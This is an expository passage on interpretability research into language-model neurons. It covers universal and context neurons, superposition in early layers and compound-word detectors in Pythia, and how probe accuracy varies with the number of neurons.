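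Many universal neurons have near-duplicates within the same model, which seems wasteful. One explanation is that the duplicates all respond to the same common feature, but each also responds to different rare ones. Another is that the model averages several imperfect detectors to reduce error. Few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, which fits both explanations. If the first explanation is right, even a universal neuron with an obvious meaning may have other, rarer meanings that a correlation over ordinary text would barely reveal.

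Universal neurons seem to be important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that ablating them changes the model's predictions much more than ablating other neurons. It also found that they emerge early in training and mostly remain universal.

### What counts as French

Gurnee and colleagues believe that their context neurons are monosemantic but emphasize that this is extremely difficult to prove. One difficulty is deciding what a neuron's label covers. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the programming-language neurons don't fire on comments in the code. Researchers could treat the response to names as an error or decide that the neuron's real feature is "French or closely associated with France". But if they widen the label whenever they find an exception, no evidence could count against monosemanticity.

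A neuron in GPT-2 Small suggests how such mixtures arise. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, examined attention heads in the first layer that spread their attention widely over the preceding text. Their combined contribution to neuron $j$, before the nonlinearity, is approximately

$$\sum_i p_i\,c_j(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the weight of position $i$ and $c_j(x_i)$ is the contribution of the token there. Gibson describes neuron 704 as distinguishing Commonwealth from American English. Spellings such as "colour" and "favour" push it up, but so do "London", "BBC" and "NHS", while "color" and "Texas" push it down. All these tokens are evidence about where a text comes from, and a sum doesn't separate spelling from subject matter.

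Models can separate a language from its culture to some extent. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) identified neurons specific to particular cultures and measured how much ablating them harmed predictions on culturally relevant text. The neurons that were not also specific to a language accounted for about 76% of that harm. If a neuron fires on both French text and French names, the reason may therefore be that this neuron mixes the two, not that models can't separate them.

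Neurons with the same language label can also differ in which scripts they respond to. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared Llama-3-8B neurons selected for Hindi only in its native script with those selected for Hindi in both that script and Latin letters. Ablating the native-script neurons multiplied perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) on Hindi by 7.7, while ablating the others had only a modest effect. Similarly, a "Greek" neuron found in parliamentary proceedings might detect the Greek alphabet rather than the language.

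It may also matter whether a neuron tracks the language of the input or the output. Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons mainly in middle layers, but *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that in models trained to follow instructions, language-selective neurons are mostly in the final layers. Neurons that close to the output might track the language the model is about to write. Ordinary text can't distinguish these possibilities, but a request to translate from French into English could.

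### Facets and separate meanings

Suppose a researcher collects the texts that activate a neuron strongly and groups them by similarity. A single group is evidence that the neuron is monosemantic. Several groups could mean that it is polysemantic, or they could be facets of one meaning, as with a neuron for cutlery. Someone still has to judge whether the groups are related. French prose and French names in English text would probably form separate groups, yet most people would see a connection between them.

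Tigges and colleagues try to reduce this dependence on judgment by grouping a neuron's activations according to which parts of the network cause them and which parts use them. They call these groups modes, and find that most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest. But they also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode. Colorado has many tornadoes, and the two words end in the same letters, so it is debatable whether this neuron has one meaning or two.

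A neuron can have unrelated meanings without causing the model any trouble. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a neuron that represents one feature of Python code and another of romance novels. The two features almost never occur together, and later layers could use the context to distinguish them. A researcher who tested this polysemantic neuron only on source code would think it had one meaning.

### Meanings too rare to find

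Even with a precise label, a second meaning may be too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose a researcher checks $n$ tokens that aren't French and the French neuron fires on none of them. If the true rate of such activations is $p$ and the tokens are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives $p\approx 3/n$. After 3 million tokens without an activation, the researcher still can't rule out a rate of one in a million, which would mean 10,000 activations in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The problem is worse if the second meaning occurs in a kind of text that the sample leaves out.

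Automated testing helps only partly. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a recent Qwen model. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text. But random text seldom contains a rare trigger. New text produced from the descriptions also activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This strongly confirms the meaning in the description but doesn't test whether the neuron has another.

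### Why the strongest examples can mislead

A common shortcut is to read the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and look for a theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this can be badly misleading. They ranked about 625,000 sentences from four datasets by single coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces to summarize a sentence.

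The top sentences for coordinate 221 in a dataset of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Someone who saw only one of these datasets could have been confident that the coordinate had the meaning suggested by that dataset.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for single coordinates, compared with 4 of the 29 sets of randomly sampled sentences. But they also found one in 27 of the 33 sets for random directions, which mix all the coordinates. A coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

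Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mainly geometric explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset have little in common with those in another.

These coordinates come from BERT's output rather than its MLPs' hidden units, so there was little reason to expect them to have clearer meanings than random directions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that MLP neurons lack clear meanings, but it does show that a convincing theme among the top examples is weak evidence of one. Gurnee and colleagues recommend also reading the strongest examples from text where the feature should be absent. For a French neuron, that could mean checking its highest activations in English novels and source code, where French examples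 would not displace those of a second meaning.

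## Word-sequence detectors and superposition

A context neuron is active on most tokens of a text, but a detector for a word sequence such as "social security" needs to respond only where the sequence ends. Common word sequences also far outnumber languages and kinds of document. Gurnee and colleagues found that these sequences share neurons in early layers, and they believe one of their cases is the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

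Detecting such sequences is useful to a model because tokens are awkward units of meaning. "Social security" is two tokens, and its meaning is not obvious from either. "Harvard" is one token after a space but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". Early layers may therefore combine tokens into a larger vocabulary of useful units. That vocabulary could include all common n-grams (sequences of n tokens), probably too many for each to have its own neuron.

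### The test on 21 compound words

Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common two-word sequences in their test text. They kept only those in which neither word had more than a 30% chance of appearing given the other. They then picked 21 compounds from these that mean something quite different from their separate words, including "prime factors", "blood pressure", "living room" and "credit card".

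For each compound, they planned a dataset of 10,000 passages, each 24 tokens long. Of these, 2,000 ended with the compound, 4,000 ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ended with its second word preceded by a different word. For "social security", a negative example might end with "social media" or "national security". The probe read the neurons at the last token. A neuron that responded only to "social" or only to "security" would therefore do badly.

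For every compound, the researchers found many neurons that each separated the positive and negative examples almost perfectly. On this evidence alone, each compound seemed to have several neurons of its own.

On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated sequences. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M, for example, responds to "prime factors" and to "International Coven". The probing dataset could not have revealed this, because nearly all its negative examples contained "prime" or "factors".

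The neuron's strongest activations are misleading too. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as the word for beauty. Someone who read only those 20 examples might have called it a German neuron and missed everything else it responds to.

### How three neurons can mark one word pair

If a neuron fires on hundreds of sequences, its activation alone is weak evidence of which one is present. Several such neurons can identify a sequence together if their other triggers differ.

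Gurnee and colleagues show this for "social security" with three neurons from the same layer. Each responds to the compound but mostly not to pairs containing only one of its words. Each also responds to other sequences, some of them more strongly than to "social security", so no threshold on one neuron isolates the compound. But those other sequences tend to activate only one of the three neurons strongly, while "social security" activates all of them. The sum of the three activations separated the compound almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. They give further examples for all 21 compounds, from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

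A small invented example shows why it can take all three neurons. Suppose four word pairs are equally common, and we want to detect S:

| Word pair | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With k = 1, the best probe on neuron 1 has a threshold of 1. It flags S and A, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.667. Neurons 2 and 3 give the same result, with B or C as the false positive.

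Adding a second neuron doesn't help. On neurons 1 and 2, S is at (2, 2), A at (4, 0) and B at (0, 4), so S lies exactly midway between A and B. A linear probe $f(a)=w_1a_1+w_2a_2+c$ therefore gives S the average of their scores:

$$f(S)=2w_1+2w_2+c=\frac{f(A)+f(B)}{2}.$$

Two numbers can't both be smaller than their average, so A or B must score at least as high as S. Any probe that flags S also flags A or B, which limits the probe's precision to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.667. By symmetry, the same is true of the other two pairs of neurons.

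With k = 3, the probe can add all three activations. S scores 6 and the others score 4, so a threshold of 5 gives an F1 of 1. A researcher who stopped at k = 2 would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that more neurons would not help.

The network could do the same if the three neurons' output vectors share a component. Their activations would then add up along that component in the residual stream, and a later neuron could apply the threshold. The results for "social security" show that the sum contains the information, but not that any later layer uses it.

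### Interference and mutually exclusive features

The drawback of sharing neurons is interference, where one feature makes another look partly active. In the invented example, word pair A produces two thirds of the sum that S does. The model has to suppress this false signal without also suppressing the real one.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, only one of two features is present, and the model has to identify which. This is fairly easy, because the feature that is present usually gives the stronger signal and a nonlinearity can remove the weaker one. In simultaneous interference, both features are present, and the model has to recognize both without mistaking their combined signal for one feature at double strength. This is much harder with a GELU.

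How often each kind of interference occurs depends on how common the features are. If two independent features each occur on a fraction $p$ of tokens, exactly one is present on $2p(1-p)$ of tokens and both are present on $p^2$. At $p=0.01$, these are 1.98% and 0.01%. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to $p$, so as features become rarer, the harder kind of interference, where both features are present, shrinks much faster than the benefit. It never occurs between different n-grams of the same length, because the same token can't complete both "social security" and "prime factors".

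In principle, a layer can mark far more word pairs this way than it has neurons. A layer of Pythia 70M has 2,048 neurons. Suppose each word pair activates its own set of three neurons at strength 1. Two different sets share at most two neurons, so the activations in a pair's own set add up to 3 when that pair is present and at most 2 when any other pair is. There are about 1.4 billion such sets, so the layer could in principle mark 1.4 billion word pairs without error, although each neuron would fire on about 2 million of them. A real layer could mark far fewer, because its neurons have only about a million input weights in total to produce these activation patterns.

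The scheme fails if two features can occur together. Two features with no neuron in common would activate six neurons, which contain 20 sets of three. The layer would then signal 20 features, 18 of which are absent.

A word pair is also either clearly present or clearly absent. A neuron needs only two inputs to detect "social security", namely the current token and information about the previous token that an attention head has copied over. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this as one reason why word pairs share neurons, while languages, for which the evidence is more gradual, seem to have dedicated neurons.

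### What toy models predict

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in networks small enough to understand completely. Their basic model compresses a vector $x$ of $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0).$$

The training loss is the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers designated as important. Each feature is zero most of the time, and the researchers varied how often.

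The simplest case has two features and one dimension. With $W=(1,-1)$ and no bias, the model stores $h=x_1-x_2$ and reconstructs the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Suppose active features have value 1. If only the first is active, $h=1$ and the model correctly outputs (1, 0). If only the second is active, $h=-1$ and it correctly outputs (0, 1). If both are active, $h=0$ and the output is (0, 0), so both features are lost. One dimension therefore works as well as two when the features are never active together.

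Without the ReLU, the model never gained from representing more features than it had dimensions, so it represented only the most important ones. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were often active, but as they became rarer, it began to represent extra features in superposition. For instance, it could arrange five features in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. A negative bias helped by pushing small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removed them. When the researchers made some features tend to occur together, the model tended to keep those features perpendicular, with interference mostly between features that rarely or never occurred together.

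These models only store features, and their hidden dimensions have no privileged basis, whereas MLP neurons also compute. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore includes a network with ReLU neurons in its hidden layer, trained to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Each input normally requires two neurons, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so the network's 40 neurons could handle only 20 of its 100 inputs this way. When inputs were often active, each neuron represented one feature. When inputs were active rarely enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons, and many neurons became polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, the network had both kinds of neuron, and those representing the most important features tended to represent only one.

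Many of the polysemantic neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would infer a single meaning and miss the others, which appear in the weaker activations. The neurons for "social security" are a partial exception, because they respond more strongly to some of their other triggers than to the compound.

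Toy models show that training can produce superposition under the right conditions, but they don't show that language models meet those conditions. The researchers chose the features, their frequencies and their importance, and nobody knows these for a real model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also points out, in its survey of later theory, that computing with features in superposition takes more resources than storing them.

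The approach has produced at least one prediction about real models. Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, whose neurons run on only some tokens, and *The Expert Strikes Back* found that neurons in these models are less polysemantic. Interference may also affect the connections between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central issue for explaining a model's behavior in general rather than on one example.

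### Evidence from weights and biases

If early layers rely on superposition to detect word sequences, their weights might show it. Gurnee and colleagues derived a prediction from an idealized model that stores $n$ mutually exclusive features in two dimensions. It places them at equal distances around a circle of radius $\alpha$ and recovers them with one ReLU neuron per feature. When one feature is active, the input to its own neuron is $\alpha^2+b$, and the input to a neighboring feature's neuron is $\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n)+b$. Perfect recovery requires the first to be 1 and the second to be no more than 0. Setting the second to exactly 0 gives

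$$\alpha^2=\frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)},\qquad b=-\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n).$$

The radius $\alpha$ is also the norm (length) of each neuron's input weight vector. As more features crowd onto the circle, both the norm and the bias grow quickly:

| Features in two dimensions | Input weight norm | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

The large weights magnify the small difference between neighboring features, and the negative bias then removes everything except the strongest signal.

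The researchers multiplied the input weight norm by the bias for every neuron in all seven Pythia models. The early layers differed strikingly from the rest, with large norms and negative biases most common there. Based on this difference and predictions from toy models, the researchers suggested that the first quarter of MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than later ones.

The paper acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. Its idealized model has one neuron for every feature, so it describes features that share dimensions of the residual stream, not features that share neurons. The paper calls it plausible that the two kinds of sharing increase together. Other causes could also produce these weights. For example, a neuron that detected only "social security" would also need a negative bias to stay off when just one of the two words was present. If inputs $x$ and $y$ are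 each 0 or 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ is positive only when both are 1. The weights therefore fit the idea that early neurons are selective detectors, but they don't show how many sequences each one detects.

### Neurons compared with random directions

A neuron that responds to many unrelated things might be no more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues returned to the compound words and compared neurons in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B with random directions. They made these by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, so each new coordinate mixed all the neurons. From each set of coordinates, they took the 100 with the largest mean difference, trained a one-coordinate probe on each, and recorded the 50 best F1 scores on new examples. They averaged the results for the random directions over five matrices.

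Individual neurons predicted the compounds better than random directions did. Typically, one to five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also had high scores. Probes that combined several neurons also tended to have a lower loss than probes that combined several random directions. As the researchers increased k, the loss fell steadily up to a certain value of k and then stopped improving. They suggest that this value may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a compound.

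These results support the view that the neuron basis is meaningful. If the model had spread its features over directions unrelated to the neurons, we wouldn't expect neurons to do better than random mixtures of them. The comparison doesn't show that there are more features than neurons, since neurons would also do better in a layer where each had one meaning. It may also understate the advantage of neurons. The negative examples all shared a word with the compound, so the task was easier than picking out the compound from all other text, and clues from the surrounding passage may have helped the random directions.

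### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, described early layers quite differently. They studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons use a ReLU, so each is either exactly zero or active. They recorded only which neurons were active on which tokens.

Many neurons in the first half of the network were "dead", meaning they stayed inactive across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% were dead. Others were active almost only on particular tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time each of them appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "school",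 "School" and "schools".

Each layer's detectors responded mostly to tokens that earlier layers' detectors had not covered. In the largest model, each layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together covered over 10,000. More than 80% of token detectors pushed the residual stream away from the token that had activated them. The "school" neuron, for example, lowered the score of "school" as the next word and raised that of "district". The researchers found similarly specialized neurons for sequences of two and three tokens.

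They concluded that early layers have enough neurons to dedicate some to single features, because these layers deal with a limited number of simple patterns. In their view, neurons become scarce only in later layers, where the concepts are more abstract and more numerous. Gurnee and colleagues concluded almost the opposite, that superposition is greatest in early layers and that middle layers seem to have dedicated neurons.

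Part of the disagreement comes from what each group looked for. Voita and colleagues searched for neurons with very few triggers, and the 5,351 token detectors they found are only about 0.2% of the neurons in the largest model. This leaves plenty of neurons that could respond to many sequences. There are also far fewer tokens than sequences, so it is much easier to have a neuron for each one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and even if only a small fraction of these are common, the common pairs could outnumber the neurons.

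The dead neurons are harder to reconcile with superposition. If features share neurons because there are too few, it is odd that the model leaves most of a layer unused. Voita and colleagues note that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. Others may have become inactive by accident during training and stayed that way, because a ReLU neuron that is never active receives no error signal that could revive it. Architecture also matters, since the 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies normalization after each block instead of before it, had no dead neurons.

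### Two premises behind the inference

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition on their own, because features whose directions are merely rotated away from the neurons would also produce them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore base their conclusion on two premises.

One is that the neuron basis is meaningful, so that a model with fewer features than neurons would tend to give each feature its own neuron. The comparison with random directions supports this for compound words. More recent work also supports it, including Arora and colleagues' finding that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for a model's features as SAE latents. But according to research that *Spectral Superposition* reviews, polysemantic neurons can arise incidentally in training even when every feature could have its own neuron.

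The other premise is that there are more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues consider this obvious, given how many phrases, facts and names a language model can recognize. GPT-3, for instance, has about 5 million neurons and can probably recognize more people than that. Most names span several tokens, so the model needs a nonlinearity to recognize the combination and retrieve facts about the person.

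This argument makes superposition plausible without counting features. A model might represent many names by combining features for profession, nationality and so on, and so need fewer features than there are people. Cammarata is among those who now deny that superposition explains polysemantic neurons. To settle the question for a given layer, someone would have to identify more features in it than it has neurons. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, and the experiment tested 21 compound words.

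## What accuracy at different values of k shows

A probe's score at k = 1 shows how well a single neuron predicts a feature. To find out how much adding neurons helps, researchers train probes for a range of k and plot the scores against k. These curves are hard to interpret because very different arrangements of features and neurons can produce the same curve.

### Drawing and reading the curve

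A logarithmic scale for k works well because going from one neuron to two usually changes accuracy more than going from 201 to 202. The plot should also include a probe on the whole layer, to show how much a linear probe can read from all its neurons, and a probe on k random neurons, to show how much almost any k neurons would reveal.

A high score at k = 1 means that one neuron nearly separates the two classes in this dataset. The slope of accuracy against k shows how much additional neurons help, until accuracy levels off. If it levels off well below a perfect score, the labels may contain errors, or the layer may not represent the feature, or may represent it in a way that a linear probe can't read.

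People often reduce the curve to one number, the smallest k that comes within some tolerance $\delta$ of the full probe:

$$k_\delta=\min\{k:\ \text{score}(k)\ \ge\ \text{score}(\text{all neurons})-\delta\}.$$

This is usually what someone means by saying that a model encodes a feature in k neurons.

In Gurnee and colleagues' earlier comparison of selection methods, one well-chosen neuron did nearly as well on average as eight. But average accuracy can rise smoothly with k even when no single feature's accuracy does. For example, half the features might plateau at k = 1 while the other half jump at various larger values of k.

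### Curves for different types of feature

Gurnee and colleagues also ran longer sweeps from k = 256 down to k = 1, using adaptive thresholding. For each model and value of k, they averaged the F1 scores of features of the same type, using each feature's best layer. The curves for parts of speech and compound words were similar in all seven Pythia models, while programming languages and facts about people seemed to need fewer neurons in larger models. Among the programming languages, HTML and XML had the lowest scores, probably because these files contain a lot of ordinary text.

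The heights of these curves are not directly comparable, because the datasets had different shares of positive examples. If the share is $p$, a probe that labels everything positive has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$:

| Type of feature | Share of positive examples | F1 if the probe labels everything positive |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language, programming language | 0.11 | 0.20 |
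| Occupation | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Part of speech, compound word | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Properties of the token's text, such as capital letters | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Gender, whether a person is alive | 0.50 | 0.67 |

An F1 of 0.67 would mean that a neuron carries information about French, but a probe for gender could get the same score without using any neuron's activations.

### The search for a falsehood neuron

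For two kinds of feature, sparse probes did badly even though dense probes did fairly well. One was whether a token contains a particular prefix or suffix. Gurnee and colleagues think there is little need for neurons dedicated to these features, because the model's initial vector for each token already contains this information.

The other was falsehood. The researchers hoped to find a neuron that responds to false statements in CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements with true and false completions. Probes with few neurons performed poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected something like confusion at an unexpected completion, not falsehood itself. A false completion such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is usually also an unlikely one, so separating the two would require false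 statements that people often make and true ones that are surprising.

The figure of 1,024 may also reflect little about the model, because the researchers usually selected neurons from a shortlist of that size. If they used that shortlist here, the curve ended at 1,024 because there were no more candidates to add.

A feature that takes hundreds of neurons to read may still have a simple representation elsewhere in the model. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a growing body of work shows that a linear probe can read the truth of a statement from the residual stream, where truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Hundreds of neurons could each add a little to those two dimensions.

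These results also depend on the dataset. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and got nearly perfect scores from layer 4 onward. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 hadn't learned truth. On negated versions of the statements, their AUROC was about 0, which means they consistently ranked false statements above true ones.

In other cases, the probes clearly captured more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how well a classifier could do from the words alone. This classifier scored 0.49, about chance, when trained on statements comparing two numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. Published probes on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.97.

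Later studies reported small sets of neurons related to truth, but in a different sense. Gao and colleagues' H-Neurons predict errors in a model's own answers, whereas the CounterFact probes had to recognize false statements in text given to the model. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activations push a model toward the true answer when it chooses between two, and found between 35 and 655 in each of six models. Setting 37 of them to zero in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 62.2% to 43.3%, while zeroing 37 random neurons left it at 62.1%. In OLMo 2 7B, zeroing 655 neurons lowered accuracy only from 50.8% to 49.4%, but that model was hardly better than guessing to begin with. Li and colleagues tuned the selection threshold by hand for each model, so a higher count doesn't show that a model spreads truth over more neurons.

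### A bend in the test loss

F1 reaches its maximum of 1 once a probe classifies every example correctly, but the logistic loss keeps falling as the probe separates the classes more widely. If every example is on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of 1, the loss is 0.313. It falls to 0.127 with a margin of 2 and to 0.018 with a margin of 4.

A network may need a wide separation between a neuron's activations when a feature is present and when it is absent. If a neuron's activation for "social security" is only slightly above its activation for other word pairs, later layers receive a noisy signal. A model might therefore use more neurons for a feature than a probe needs to classify it.

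Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the point where the test loss for compound words stopped improving may indicate this larger number. Until then, the loss fell roughly as a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so the change appears as a bend.

However, the loss curve also bent when the probes used random mixtures of neurons, which there is no reason to think the model uses as units. The bend may instead depend on the amount of training data, the penalty or errors in the labels, all of which limit how far the loss can fall. To test whether the bend reflects something about the model, a researcher could check whether it stays at the same k when the dataset grows, and whether ablating that many neurons removes the model's ability to use the compound.

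### The smallest sets for linguistic tasks

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues measured $k_\delta$ for four linguistic tasks in four older models: the recurrent model ELMo, its transformer version T-ELMo, and the transformers BERT and XLNet. The paper's "neurons" are the coordinates of a word's representation across all layers, not MLP neurons. The researchers ranked the coordinates with an elastic-net probe, then trained new probes on larger and larger sets of them until accuracy came close to that of a probe trained on all coordinates.

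The table shows how many coordinates they needed, first with a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points and then with a tolerance of 2:

| Task | BERT (9,984 coordinates) | XLNet (9,984) | T-ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 / 250 | 400 / 250 | 430 / 215 | 368 / 153 |
| Word meaning categories | 400 / 250 | 400 / 400 | 716 / 286 | 307 / 307 |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 1,000 / 600 | 1,000 / 600 | 860 / 430 | 983 / 614 |
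| Detailed syntactic roles | 1,500 / 698 | 1,500 / 734 | 2,365 / 716 | 1,014 / 675 |

The syntactic tasks in the last two rows needed more coordinates in every model. The tolerance mattered about as much as the task. For syntactic roles in T-ELMo, accepting another 1.5 points of error reduced the number of coordinates from 2,365 to 716. The counts are also rough, since both tolerances gave 400 coordinates for meaning categories in XLNet even though the reported accuracies were 92.6% and 90.9%.

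Each count covers a whole set of labels. There are a few dozen parts of speech, so 400 coordinates amount to roughly ten per label. This is one reason the counts are much larger than the about 35 BERT dimensions that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues needed for a single grammatical property. Within a task, some labels, such as interjections and the word "to", needed few coordinates, while others, such as plural proper nouns, needed many.

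Durrani and colleagues also kept 20% of the coordinates and set the rest to zero, without retraining the probe. For parts of speech in BERT, the top 20% gave an accuracy of 90.2% and a random 20% gave 28.5%. For syntactic roles, the top 20% did only slightly better than a random 20% (75.1% against 71.1%), which suggests that this information is spread widely through BERT.

### Different causes, similar curves

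Low accuracy at k = 1 and high accuracy at a slightly larger k may be a sign of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this pattern may also be a sign of composition, in which the labeled feature is an intersection or union of simpler ones.

The earlier example of a living female soccer player is an intersection of three properties, each with its own neuron. If all eight combinations of the properties are equally common, one example in eight is positive. A probe on one neuron flags half of the examples, which gives a precision of 1/4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4. With two neurons, the precision is 1/2 and the F1 is 0.667. With three, the F1 is 1.

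As an example of a union, suppose "athlete" covers five equally common kinds of athlete, each with its own neuron. A probe on one neuron finds a fifth of the athletes and has no false positives, so its F1 is 0.333. (This assumes athletes are at most a fifth of the examples. Otherwise, labeling everyone an athlete would give a higher F1.) Each further neuron adds another fifth to the recall, until the F1 reaches 1 at k = 5.

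Superposition can produce the same curve as the intersection. If each of the three neurons takes a value of +1 or −1, as gated neurons allow, there are eight possible patterns. Instead of combinations of three properties, these patterns can stand for eight unrelated word pairs, no two of which ever occur together, so that three neurons represent eight features. Olah describes this kind of dense code, comparing it to the way four bits can represent 16 numbers. A probe for the word pair with the pattern (+1, +1, +1) again scores 0.4 with one neuron, 0.667 with two and 1 with all three.

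So can a rotation without any superposition. Suppose a layer has eight neurons and eight features, only one of which is present at a time. Label each feature with three signs $s_1, s_2, s_3$, each +1 or −1, and let it produce the activations

$$(1,\ s_1,\ s_2,\ s_3,\ s_1s_2,\ s_1s_3,\ s_2s_3,\ s_1s_2s_3).$$

The dot product of the activations for two features with signs $s$ and $t$ is

$$(1+s_1t_1)(1+s_2t_2)(1+s_3t_3),$$

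which is zero whenever they differ in at least one sign. The eight features therefore have perpendicular directions, and there are no more features than neurons. But a probe that reads the second, third and fourth neurons gets the same data as in the previous two cases.

| Cause | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection of three features | 0.4 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
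| Eight features in superposition on three neurons | 0.4 | 0.667 | 1 | – | – |
| Eight features rotated across eight neurons | 0.4 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Union of five subtypes | 0.333 | 0.571 | 0.75 | 0.889 | 1 |

The earlier example of three neurons for one word pair shows that superposition doesn't have a characteristic accuracy curve either, since adding the second neuron didn't improve accuracy.

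### Telling the causes apart

A union is the easiest to recognize because only one of the selected neurons fires on each positive example, whereas all of them fire in an intersection. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to the names of athletes in particular sports, and only one of them fired for each athlete.

They then computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most of these neurons responded to anything related to their sport, not only to athletes. The hockey neuron was an exception and seemed to respond to Canada. The dataset could not have shown this, because athletes with a Canadian connection are often hockey players.

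Even when a concept is clearly a union of narrower features, the model may not represent the broader concept itself. Olah imagines a network with a separate neuron for every combination of color and shape. A linear probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, but Olah doesn't think such a network has a "red" feature.

Checking which neurons fire together can't distinguish an intersection from superposition. In the example with eight patterns, the activations are identical in both cases, so the researcher has to find out what each neuron responds to in other text. If one neuron responds to women in general and another to soccer in general, the feature is probably a composition. If the neurons respond to unrelated things, superposition and rotation are both possible. This test can fail when things that seem unrelated share a property people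 have no word for. A network can also combine composition and superposition, for example by representing color and shape separately while several colors share neurons.

As the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, telling superposition from rotation requires counting features, which Gurnee and colleagues did not attempt for compound words. Their comparison with random directions can be evidence against a rotation across the whole layer, but not against one that involves only eight neurons, as in the example, because those eight would still do much better than mixtures of thousands of neurons.

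Superposition can also keep a linear probe from reaching a high plateau. In the example with eight patterns, four word pairs have patterns with an odd number of +1s. The three activations determine whether one of these four pairs is present, yet no linear probe on those activations can exceed an F1 of 0.75. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulations where the true concepts were known. Linear probes failed as superposition increased, while a method that was given the concepts' directions and searched for a few active ones was at least 97% accurate on new combinations. A low plateau is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

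### What moves the curve

The number of neurons a feature seems to need can change for reasons other than the model, such as the choice of negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues probed for tokens in the numerator of a fraction in their data on mathematical formulas. Half of the negatives were denominator tokens and half were random tokens. About 26% of the examples were positive, so a neuron that fires on every part of a fraction and on nothing else would have an F1 of 0.58. If all the negatives were random tokens, few of them would belong to fractions, and the same neuron would score close to 1 as a "numerator" neuron.

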